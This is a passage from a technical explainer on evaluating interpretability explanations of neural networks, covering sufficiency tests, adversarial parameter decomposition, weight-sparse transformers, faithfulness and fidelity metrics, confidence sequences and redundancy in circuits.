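To get the 55 per cent, let b and c be the random strengths of B and C. With A at 0.6, the answer is "yes" if 1.2 + 2b − 4c is positive, that is, if c is below 0.3 + b/2. Since b averages 0.5, the probability of a "yes" is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55.

Every robust set here contains C, the only rule that votes "no". Keeping C holds its strength at 0.1, but if C is left out, its strength can rise to 1 and outweigh the other rules. A robust explanation of a "yes" may therefore have to include the parts that count against it, because the answer depends on their staying weak. Under random replacement, enlarging a set can make "yes" less likely. Adding B to A lowers the chance of "yes" from 55 to 45 per cent, because B's actual strength of 0.3 is below its random average.

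The permitted range matters as much as the definition. If strengths could vary only between zero and their intact values, A alone would be robust, with a worst output of 1.14. A robust set can fail the baseline test if the fixed replacement lies outside the range. Searching for the worst replacement with an optimiser can show that a set is insufficient, but can't prove that it is sufficient, because a better optimiser might find a worse replacement.

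### Sufficient pixel sets

In image classification, the set consists of pixels, and a small sufficient set may be meaningless to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reduced small photographs to 5 per cent of their pixels. Networks trained on full images still classified them with very high accuracy, but people classified only 19.2 per cent correctly, compared with roughly 94 per cent of the originals. The remaining pixels are enough for the network under that masking, and their strangeness to people is a finding about the network.

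*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared classifiers using minimal sufficient pixel sets. The sets differed in size and position between architectures, and ConvNeXt and EVA models stood out from the rest. Misclassified images had larger sets than correctly classified ones, whereas the 2020 paper reported the opposite. The two papers used different models and searches, so set size is not yet a reliable sign of error. ConvAD's results also showed that the sets depend on the fill used for masked pixels, so differences between architectures may partly reflect how each network reacts to masking.

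A *verifier* can replace sampling with proof. It calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class, across all permitted changes to the input. If the bound is positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example with a particular ReLU gate open or closed, and tries again. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, combine this with greedy removal. Their worked example is a small classifier for breast-cancer data with nine features, each of which may change by up to 0.6:

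1. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can all vary together without changing the prediction.
2. When feature 6 varies as well, it finds an input with a different prediction, so feature 6 has to stay fixed.
3. For feature 7 it runs out of time.

The standard method then fixes feature 7 too, as a precaution, and ends with features 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation, including 9 only because of another timeout. De Palma and colleagues instead label feature 7 "unknown" and let it keep varying. The verifier then finds changed predictions when it frees feature 8 or feature 9. Their explanation is larger (6, 7, 8 and 9), but it separates features 6, 8 and 9, which have a demonstrated effect, from feature 7, which is unresolved. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard explanation covered so much of the image that it was useless, while the pixels with a demonstrated effect formed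 a small, readable group.

The proof shows only that the prediction tolerates limited changes to pixels outside the set. A pixel that may change by at most 0.25 keeps much of its original value, so the prediction could still change if those pixels were removed.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such proofs to circuits in vision models, certifying that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs or a continuous range of patched values. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the dataset used to find it changes. Stability alone doesn't establish sufficiency, since a search can make the same mistake on every dataset, but in tests on ResNet, a vision transformer and GPT-2, the certified circuits were smaller and more sufficient than uncertified ones.

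### Adversarial parameter decomposition

All these methods take the components as given, but a single computation may be spread over several attention heads, and one neuron may take part in several computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, learn the components as well. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder Δ:

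W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part uvᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix, which multiplies u by the dot product of v and the input. For example, if v = (3, 0) and u = (1, 2), the input (x₁, x₂) produces 3x₁ times (1, 2). A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the decomposition can separate computations that share neurons.

For every part at every token position, a second network predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. This network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. VPD then multiplies each part by a mask:

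m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, one with g = 0.4 may vary from 0.4 to 1, and one with g = 0 may be anywhere from off to fully on. The remainder Δ always has g = 0. The model's output must stay nearly the same for *every* choice of the r values, so every set that contains the important parts must suffice, not just the important parts alone.

Two parts that cancel each other show why VPD's requirement is stricter. If one adds 5 to a logit and the other subtracts 5, dropping both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in a test that drops everything outside the set. Dropping just one moves the logit by 5, so both are important under VPD's requirement.

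The requirement also excludes explanations that merely memorise answers. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate part for each training input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Each invented part passes the ordinary sufficiency test, although it is unrelated to how the model works. It fails when the other invented parts can also be switched on, because they interfere. If a decomposition meets the requirement, explanations of separate predictions can be combined, because the parts that matter for either of two inputs will together still give the right output on both.

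Training can't test every mask, so it uses two samples of them. It draws the r values at random for one, and for the other it uses gradient ascent to find values that damage the output as much as possible. Further terms in the loss keep the importances low, penalize parts that are important on too many inputs, and shrink the remainder.

An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 to a logit or subtract 0.01 from it, and the contributions cancel. An adversary could drop the 50 negative ones and shift the logit by 0.5, even though none of the circuits matters in normal use. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same r values for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults.

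### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 parts, or 2.1 per cent of those in use, had an importance above zero at each token position.

The next table gives the loss with different parts switched on. The last column is the share of the original model's training after which it had reached the same loss:

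| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important parts switched on, the model predicts text no better than it did 12 per cent of the way through training, as the last column shows. The gap in loss is therefore substantial, even though the values look close together.

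Adversarial masks do far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet its own requirement, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking whether the decomposition is robust to the removals that people would actually want to perform.

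### What random masks missed

The most useful result for other circuit research comes from a single sentence, "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the parts behind this prediction. One search tested only the chosen set, and the other also used random and adversarial masks:

| Test | 6-part set (simple search) | 150-part set (adversarial search) |
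|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. They also produce "her" in "The lady lost her crown." Testing with random masks didn't reveal that anything was missing, but a few steps of adversarial optimisation, changing only parts outside the set, made "her" almost impossible. The six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the computations that favour other words. Including random masks in the search produced a set of 14 parts that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

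Failing the adversarial test might not show that the six-part account is wrong, since the adversary could be creating combinations the model would never produce. A second example answers this objection better. The model completes "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547. Removing certain layer-1 attention parts from the otherwise intact model cuts this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same parts from a 158-part circuit, with everything outside the circuit off, the probability stayed at about 1. Here the ordinary sufficiency test missed parts that a simple removal had already shown to be important, while the adversarial test detected their loss, with the probability falling to 0.021.

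The 150-part set is not a complete explanation either. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match to 0.586, which explains why the larger set reaches 1.000. The larger set's size also depends on how heavily the search penalises each extra part. The comparison does show that six parts can be enough to produce an answer without fully explaining how the model produces it.

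### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have small circuits from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, masks were trained to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, with every dropped node held at its average over the training data. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

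The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

Deleting the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Stronger evidence comes from a circuit that counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made those errors, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A set that passed the pruning test by chance would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction about new inputs.

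Still, holding the rest of the network at its average shows only baseline sufficiency. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test in which any value an irrelevant node takes in training must be an acceptable replacement. In early experiments, they found even this part of the test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is only modestly less rigorous, because unnatural values should usually make a circuit look worse. The princess example casts some doubt on this, since six parts did better than the full model because their competitors were switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a search learns masks without an adversary. Gao's circuits have some protection because one mask has to work for every prompt in a task and at every token position, which leaves less room for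 a set to succeed by accident than a search on a single sentence does.

After choosing the nodes, the pruning procedure rescales and shifts the final logits, a step that Gao and colleagues are not sure is justified in general. It also often leaves unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand. The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't explain a frontier model directly. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between their internal values. In two small tests, changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction.

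## Measuring sufficiency, comprehensiveness and fidelity

A pruning test has only a yes-or-no result, which isn't enough to compare two explanations of the same prediction. Researchers therefore score an explanation by how much the output changes when they remove the parts it includes, and how much it changes when they keep only those parts.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define a score for each test. The explanation is a set of words r from the text x, and m is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text:

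comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without the words. A lower "sufficiency" score is better because it means the words are more sufficient, so *sufficiency gap* is a clearer name. A set's sufficiency gap equals the comprehensiveness of everything outside the set.

ERASER separately measures how well the chosen words overlap with the words people marked as evidence. This overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may have relied on other words.

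The same formulas work for components. In the three-rule model, with changes measured in the score, three possible explanations of the "yes" compare as follows:

| Explanation | Output with only these rules | Sufficiency gap | Output without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | −0.6 | −4.0 | 5.4 |
| A | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 1.14 | 0.26 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

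Keeping only A and B preserves the "yes", and removing them flips it to "no". Measured in probabilities, their sufficiency gap is −0.079 and their comprehensiveness is 0.784. Rule A alone has the same sufficiency gap but far lower comprehensiveness, because B still votes "yes" when A is removed.

If a lower gap is always better, the pair A and B ranks above the pair A and C, even though A and C come closer to the original score of 1.4.

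The *decision-flip rate* ignores the size of the change:

flip rate = inputs whose predicted class changes / all inputs tested

A good explanation gives a high flip rate when the experimenter removes it and a low flip rate when the experimenter keeps only the explanation. The flip rate requires only the predicted class, so it works on models whose probabilities aren't available.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, object to any test that erases words. Suppose two sentences differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a model classifies them as positive and negative. If the last word is the correct explanation for both, erasing it leaves two identical texts. The model gives them the same label, so one of the correct explanations fails the flip test. Ge and colleagues instead search for new values of the features in the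 explanation that change the prediction, then divide the flip rate by the average size of the edit. For categories such as occupation, they allow every edit to count as the same size. Adding features to an explanation can then raise its score but never lower it, because the search has more values to try.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Many explanations rank the parts instead of choosing a set. Mysore's deletion curves test such a ranking by plotting the model's error as parts are removed. Other deletion curves plot the model's confidence, which falls quickly if the ranking is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An *insertion curve* starts with every part removed and restores the most important ones first, so a larger area is better.

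Suppose the three-rule model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 with no rules left. Deleting A, then B, then C changes the probability from 0.80 to 0.62, then 0.02, then 0.5, and the area under this curve, scaled to a width of 1, is 0.43. Deleting them in the opposite order gives 0.80, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.5, with an area of 0.80. Inserting the rules in the order A, B, C gives the same area of 0.80, because it passes through the same sets of rules in reverse.

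### The two circuit scores of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuit researchers usually rescale the output so that results from different tasks are comparable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its value on a counterfactual prompt. The measure m is the difference in logits between the right answers to the original and counterfactual prompts. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of the full model's preference for the right answer, and one with f = 1 recovers all of it. The value of f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer.

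Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the parts that help the model do the task, and finding every part that affects it in either direction. They therefore define two scores. For a method that produces circuits C_k of different sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) are:

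CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

For CPR, higher is better. For CMD, 0 is best, and it means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. With an output of 0 for the empty three-rule model, adding the rules in three different orders gives:

| Order | f with 0, 1, 2 and 3 rules | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 1.43, 1.43, 1 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| A, C, B | 0, 1.43, 0.82, 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
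| C, A, B | 0, −2.86, 0.82, 1 | −0.51 | 1.51 |

The order A, B, C ranks the rules by the signed change in the prediction when each is dropped alone, and it has the best CPR. The order A, C, B ranks them by the absolute size of that change, and it has the best CMD because adding C, the opposing rule, early pulls the output back toward 1.4.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding strong negative components, because their smallest circuits then contain little else. For example, the order C, A, B would be the right ranking by absolute effect if C had the largest effect, but it has by far the worst CMD. That paper puts its CMD results in an appendix, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD, so the main results of two papers on the same benchmark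 may not be comparable.

The benchmark approximates the integrals by testing ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) counts a node as all its outgoing edges, and one of a node's d neurons as 1/d of that. Averaging over sizes stops a method from winning through a lucky threshold. But circuits with more than 20 per cent of the edges make up four-fifths of the range, and these are much larger than the circuits people can hope to read.

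### Opposite meanings of "fidelity"

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found inconsistent terminology and no standard protocol. "Fidelity" is particularly confusing because a high value can mean either that the output changed a lot or that it hardly changed.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" for two measures of lost accuracy. Fid⁺ is the drop in accuracy after removing the explanation, so higher values are better. Fid⁻ is the drop after removing everything except the explanation, so lower values are better. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines fidelity as 1 minus the average disagreement between a model and a simplified version of it, so a high value means the two mostly agree.

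A framework for auditing explanations mixes up the two meanings. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, replace the k most important features with their averages and compute:

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Under this formula, a value near 1 means that removing the features barely changes the prediction, although according to the text it means that removing them "noticeably shifts the prediction". If the prediction stays at 0.9, F_k is 1 − 0/0.9 = 1. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, F_k is 1 − 0.8/0.9 = 0.11.

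The reported results follow the formula, since they mostly fall as more features are removed. For a neural network that predicts malnutrition levels in Madagascar, removing LIME's top three features gives a score of 0.984, compared with 0.839 for SHAP's top three. Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's score as evidence that its three features are important, but under the formula it means that removing them changed the prediction by less than 2 per cent, while removing SHAP's changed it by 16 per cent.

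Their overall *Trust Score* averages fidelity with a measure of stability. On this network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729. If we replace each fidelity value with 1 minus that value, as the text's definition requires, the scores become about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which reverses the ranking.

### Saturated confidence and the number of parts kept

A removal score can also be low because the model was very sure of its answer. If a removal lowers the logit from 10 to 6, the probability barely changes, so comprehensiveness measured in probabilities is almost zero even though the explanation accounts for 40 per cent of the logit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoids this by measuring changes in logits.

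XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, had a fidelity of 0.620 under SHAP's ranking whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3 features or 82 of the 83. They attribute this strange result to saturation, but a saturated model would barely react and, as they point out, would score close to 1 on their formula. A score of 0.620 means that the prediction moved by about 38 per cent. The top three features may account for nearly all the change that averaging can cause. The paper's advice to check for overconfidence before auditing explanations is still sensible.

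Faithfulness scores can also depend on how much of the input an explanation keeps. Some measures keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method assigning higher importance scores overall therefore keeps more words, and can preserve the prediction better for that reason alone.

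Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second 1.3. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the resulting scores average a fixed target π. For a target of 0.5, the second method needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into those of the first. Testing many values of π then shows whether a few words are enough or the evidence is spread over the whole text.

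They also run each test both with the attention weights frozen and with the weights recomputed.

### Breast scans and the choice of replacement

A score also depends on the replacement value, sometimes enough to change what the explanation is about. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the indirect-object task as an example. With zero ablation, a circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. With mean ablation, the average values already supply that, so the circuit only has to select the right name. A circuit that scores well under one method may therefore not score well under the other, and comparing a circuit with a published "true" circuit can be misleading if the published one was found with a different ablation.

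Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, demonstrate how much the replacement matters in practice. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, and used several methods to produce *saliency maps*, which highlight the regions that supposedly drove each prediction. They then drew deletion curves, removing patches in four ways: filling them with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or *attention masking*, which stops the transformer from attending to the patch at all. The table gives the area under the curve for a random ranking and the two best methods, where lower is better:

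| Removal | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than random. With attention masking, the two best methods did far better than random with the same maps. The black value was well outside the range of the scans and probably disrupted the model wherever the patches were. A model that ignored the scan and always gave the same three probabilities would average 0.333 across the classes, and even random black patches brought the score close to that.

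Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker for the top two methods, whose 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap under every replacement. The change in their advantage over random is much larger and more convincing.

They recommend attention masking because it removes a patch from the computation without needing a fill value. This is a better reason to prefer it than its wide separation of methods, since a test can separate methods for the wrong reasons. However, attention masking only works for models with attention.

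Another problem was that some maps show evidence for one class and others show whatever the model attended to. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random. Much of its lead over attention-based maps therefore came from targeting a specific class. They recommend comparing the two kinds of map separately.

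Different explanations can also have similarly good scores. On scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps but had similar scores.

### Adapting the model to the test

The other main remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest in each input, across the whole dataset, and trains a new model on what remains. A large fall in accuracy counts in the explanation's favour. Zheng and colleagues point out that the pattern of deletions can reveal the correct label. If an explanation always removes the outline of the object, the new model can learn to recognise the object from the shape of the deleted region.

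Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another information leak. Parts of a bird may count against "kite" because they are even stronger evidence for another species. They get negative scores, so ROAR removes them last, and the retrained model learns to recognise kites from them. With 90 per cent of the features removed, all three explanation methods in their small-scale tests scored worse than random under ROAR. Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so high accuracy indicates a good explanation. Their fastest version retrains only the model's final layer and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

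The main evidence offered for the score is that it ranks the methods in the order that existing theories predict. This is a weak check, because the score is meant to test whether those theories hold for real models.

In a stronger test of fidelity scores, Zheng and colleagues add increasing amounts of random noise to the output of a good explanation method, so that the correct ranking of the explanations is known in advance. Ordinary fidelity scores were sometimes higher for completely random explanations than for ones that matched the known answer. Their version, F-Fidelity, recovered the correct ranking more reliably on images, text and time series.

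F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements randomly masked. The test then removes random parts of the explanation, up to the same fraction of the input. For an input of 1,000 pixels with β = 0.1, it removes at most 100 pixels at a time, even if the explanation contains 400. The training masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal which elements an explanation selected. But as with masked fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model may not use the same features as the original.

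### Optimising for the score, and circular tests

Even a well-designed score becomes less informative once people optimise for it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency results without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Full texts, extracted words and texts with those words removed look very different, so a model can distinguish them and output high confidence for the extracted words and lower confidence for the texts with words missing.

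The explanation can be optimised too. Cai and colleagues cite 2024 work that searched directly for the deletion order that changes the prediction most. Such an order gets an excellent deletion score because it was chosen to do so, but it may describe how to break the model rather than how the model reached its answer.

Grading a removal-based explanation by removal is partly circular. If a method picks the set whose removal lowers the score most, and the test measures how far removing that set lowers the score, no other method can do better. The test can still be informative if it uses different removals from the ones that produced the explanation. In the three-rule model, dropping A and B separately changes the score by 0.9 and 0.26, but dropping both changes it by 5.4. The joint effect can't be inferred from the single removals, so a joint removal tests something they did not measure.

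The best way to avoid this circularity is to test methods on a model whose workings are already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a specific circuit for the indirect-object task, then measured how often each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. Ge and colleagues used logistic regression, where each feature's weight shows its influence. These tests don't rely on removal to define the right answer, but a method that succeeds on simple or purpose-built models may still fail on a large language model.

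### Random controls, consistency and specificity

Removing any large set of components is likely to hurt a model, even if none of them has a special role in the task. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

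If the intact model gets 80 per cent right, removing the random set leaves 60 per cent and removing the circuit leaves 20 per cent, then the necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. A positive value means that removing the circuit lowers accuracy more than removing the random set does. A matched random set can be hard to find. In the Gemma 2 models, more than 93 per cent of the components in the circuits from one search method were MLP blocks, which leaves few other MLP blocks to draw from.

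A circuit can pass this test and still reveal little about a task. To check whether the model uses the same parts on every input, Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then counted the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These shared components made up 88.6 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

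The results for specificity were the opposite. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing the circuits of other tasks. The gap was 0.7 percentage points for heads and MLP blocks, and 29.4 for neurons.

These figures come from the search method EAP-IG. With another method, RelP, the specificity gap for heads and MLP blocks was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical sets, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of search method therefore affected these circuits more than the choice of task did. A claim that a set is "the circuit for addition" is better supported if a second method finds a similar set.

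### Confidence bounds that allow repeated looking

Every score in this section is an average over a limited number of runs. Asiaee asks researchers to specify which inputs and interventions the average is meant to represent, and then to give it a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound due to Hoeffding guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after this many runs:

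n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs. The guarantee holds only if the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every 100 runs and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop on a lucky fluctuation.

A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every run, with a 95 per cent chance that *all* of them contain the true value. One way to build it is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the runs, giving the nth run a share proportional to 1/n². These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however long the experiment lasts. This makes the interval wider, with a margin of about 0.11 instead of 0.05 after 738 runs. Asiaee also uses a version that narrows faster when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit on the indirect-object task, this version took 102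 runs to establish that the circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 runs for the simpler version.

If an experimenter tests many circuits and reports the best, the intervals must be wider still. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of circuits tested.

The interval applies only to the interventions specified and doesn't show whether they are the right test. The choice of interventions can affect fidelity more than sampling error does. Asiaee reduced a digit-recognition network from 512 hidden units to 256, replaced some of the remaining units' values with their values on another image, and tested whether the full and reduced networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the fidelity of one reduced network was 0.990. At 50 per cent, it was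 0.689.

### Whether effects carry over to other models

Outside researchers can't open most commercial models, so they often study an open model and hope that the results carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give "fidelity" yet another meaning, the agreement between two models. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes/no questions about short passages, removed one sentence or word at a time, and recorded how far the log-odds of "yes" moved. They then computed r², the squared correlation, between each pair of models. A value of 1 would mean that one model's results predict the other's perfectly, up to a change of scale:

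| Compared between models | Median r², removing sentences | Median r², removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before removal | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Change caused by removal | 0.451 | 0.168 |

Models that agree on the answer often disagree about which words it depends on. Noise explains only part of this disagreement, since repeated measurements of the sentence effects show that agreement could reach at least 0.913.

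The difference between the two rows is partly misleading, however, because two models that both get most answers right will have correlated log-odds simply from answering "yes" and "no" to the same questions. Once the right answer is held constant, the models agree about as poorly in their confidence as in the effects of removing sentences. Where the right answer is "yes", the agreement was 0.498 for the log-odds and 0.428 for the effects of removing sentences. Where it is "no", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429.

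Models with similar internals can respond differently to removal. The open models' average attention to each sentence agreed closely (median r² 0.904), but one model's attention barely predicted the effects of removal in another (median r² 0.002).

Transfer worked better on prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer of the open model Qwen 2.5-14B. That sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o in 82 per cent of these cases, against 29 per cent by chance. On the remaining prompts the figure was 47 per cent. All of these experiments removed parts of the input, because users can't remove a head or a neuron from the closed models. The experiments therefore can't show whether the effects of dropping internal components transfer any better.

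## When dropping a component shows nothing: redundancy and self-repair

Dropping either rule A or rule B from the three-rule model doesn't change its answer of "yes", but dropping both leaves only rule C and a score of −4. An experimenter who dropped the rules one at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although the model answers "yes" only when at least one of them is present.

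The *interaction* between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = 5.4 − 0.9 − 0.26 ≈ 4.24

The interaction comes entirely from the divisor. C accounts for a tenth of the total strength in the intact model, a quarter when A is dropped, and all of it when both A and B are dropped. With the divisor frozen at 1.0, dropping A changes the score by 1.2, dropping B by 0.6, and dropping both by 1.8, so the interaction is zero.

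Freezing doesn't make the answer less redundant, though. The frozen scores are 0.2 without A, 0.8 without B and −0.4 without both, so the answer is still "yes" after dropping either one but not after dropping both. The change in score from dropping both now equals the sum of the changes from dropping each, but A and B still interact in their effect on the answer because it depends on whether the score is above zero.

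### Overdetermined causes and broken chains

Dropping one component is a form of the *but-for test* that courts use, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea. In the usual counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks arrive at once and either is enough to break the bottle, it would still have broken if only one child had thrown, so neither throw passes the test. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw caused the break but fails the test, because Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle.

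Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research tests components by dropping them without allowing for redundancy. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, dropping either one barely lowers it, and the experimenter discards both. It is unclear how often this happens. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and pointed out that components with the same effect usually add up, so dropping any one of them has a measurable effect. The demonstrated cases were of preemption, where a backup matters only once the usual component is gone. Mueller writes that dropping one component at a time finds the usual component and misses only the backup, but a backup that makes up for the whole loss would hide both.

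Dependence also doesn't always carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but nobody would say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy network with the same structure. One component outputs x = 3, a later component reads x and outputs f = −x, and the final output is x + f. The final output is 3 − 3 = 0, and it is still 0 when x is dropped. The later component depends on x and the final output depends on the later component, but the final output doesn't depend on x.

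They call this *erasure* and contrast it with *self-repair*, where f is 0 while x has its normal value and 3 when x is dropped, so the output is 3 + 0 before the drop and 0 + 3 after it. The total effect of x is zero in both cases, so the experimenter has to look at how f, the later component, responded to tell erasure from self-repair.

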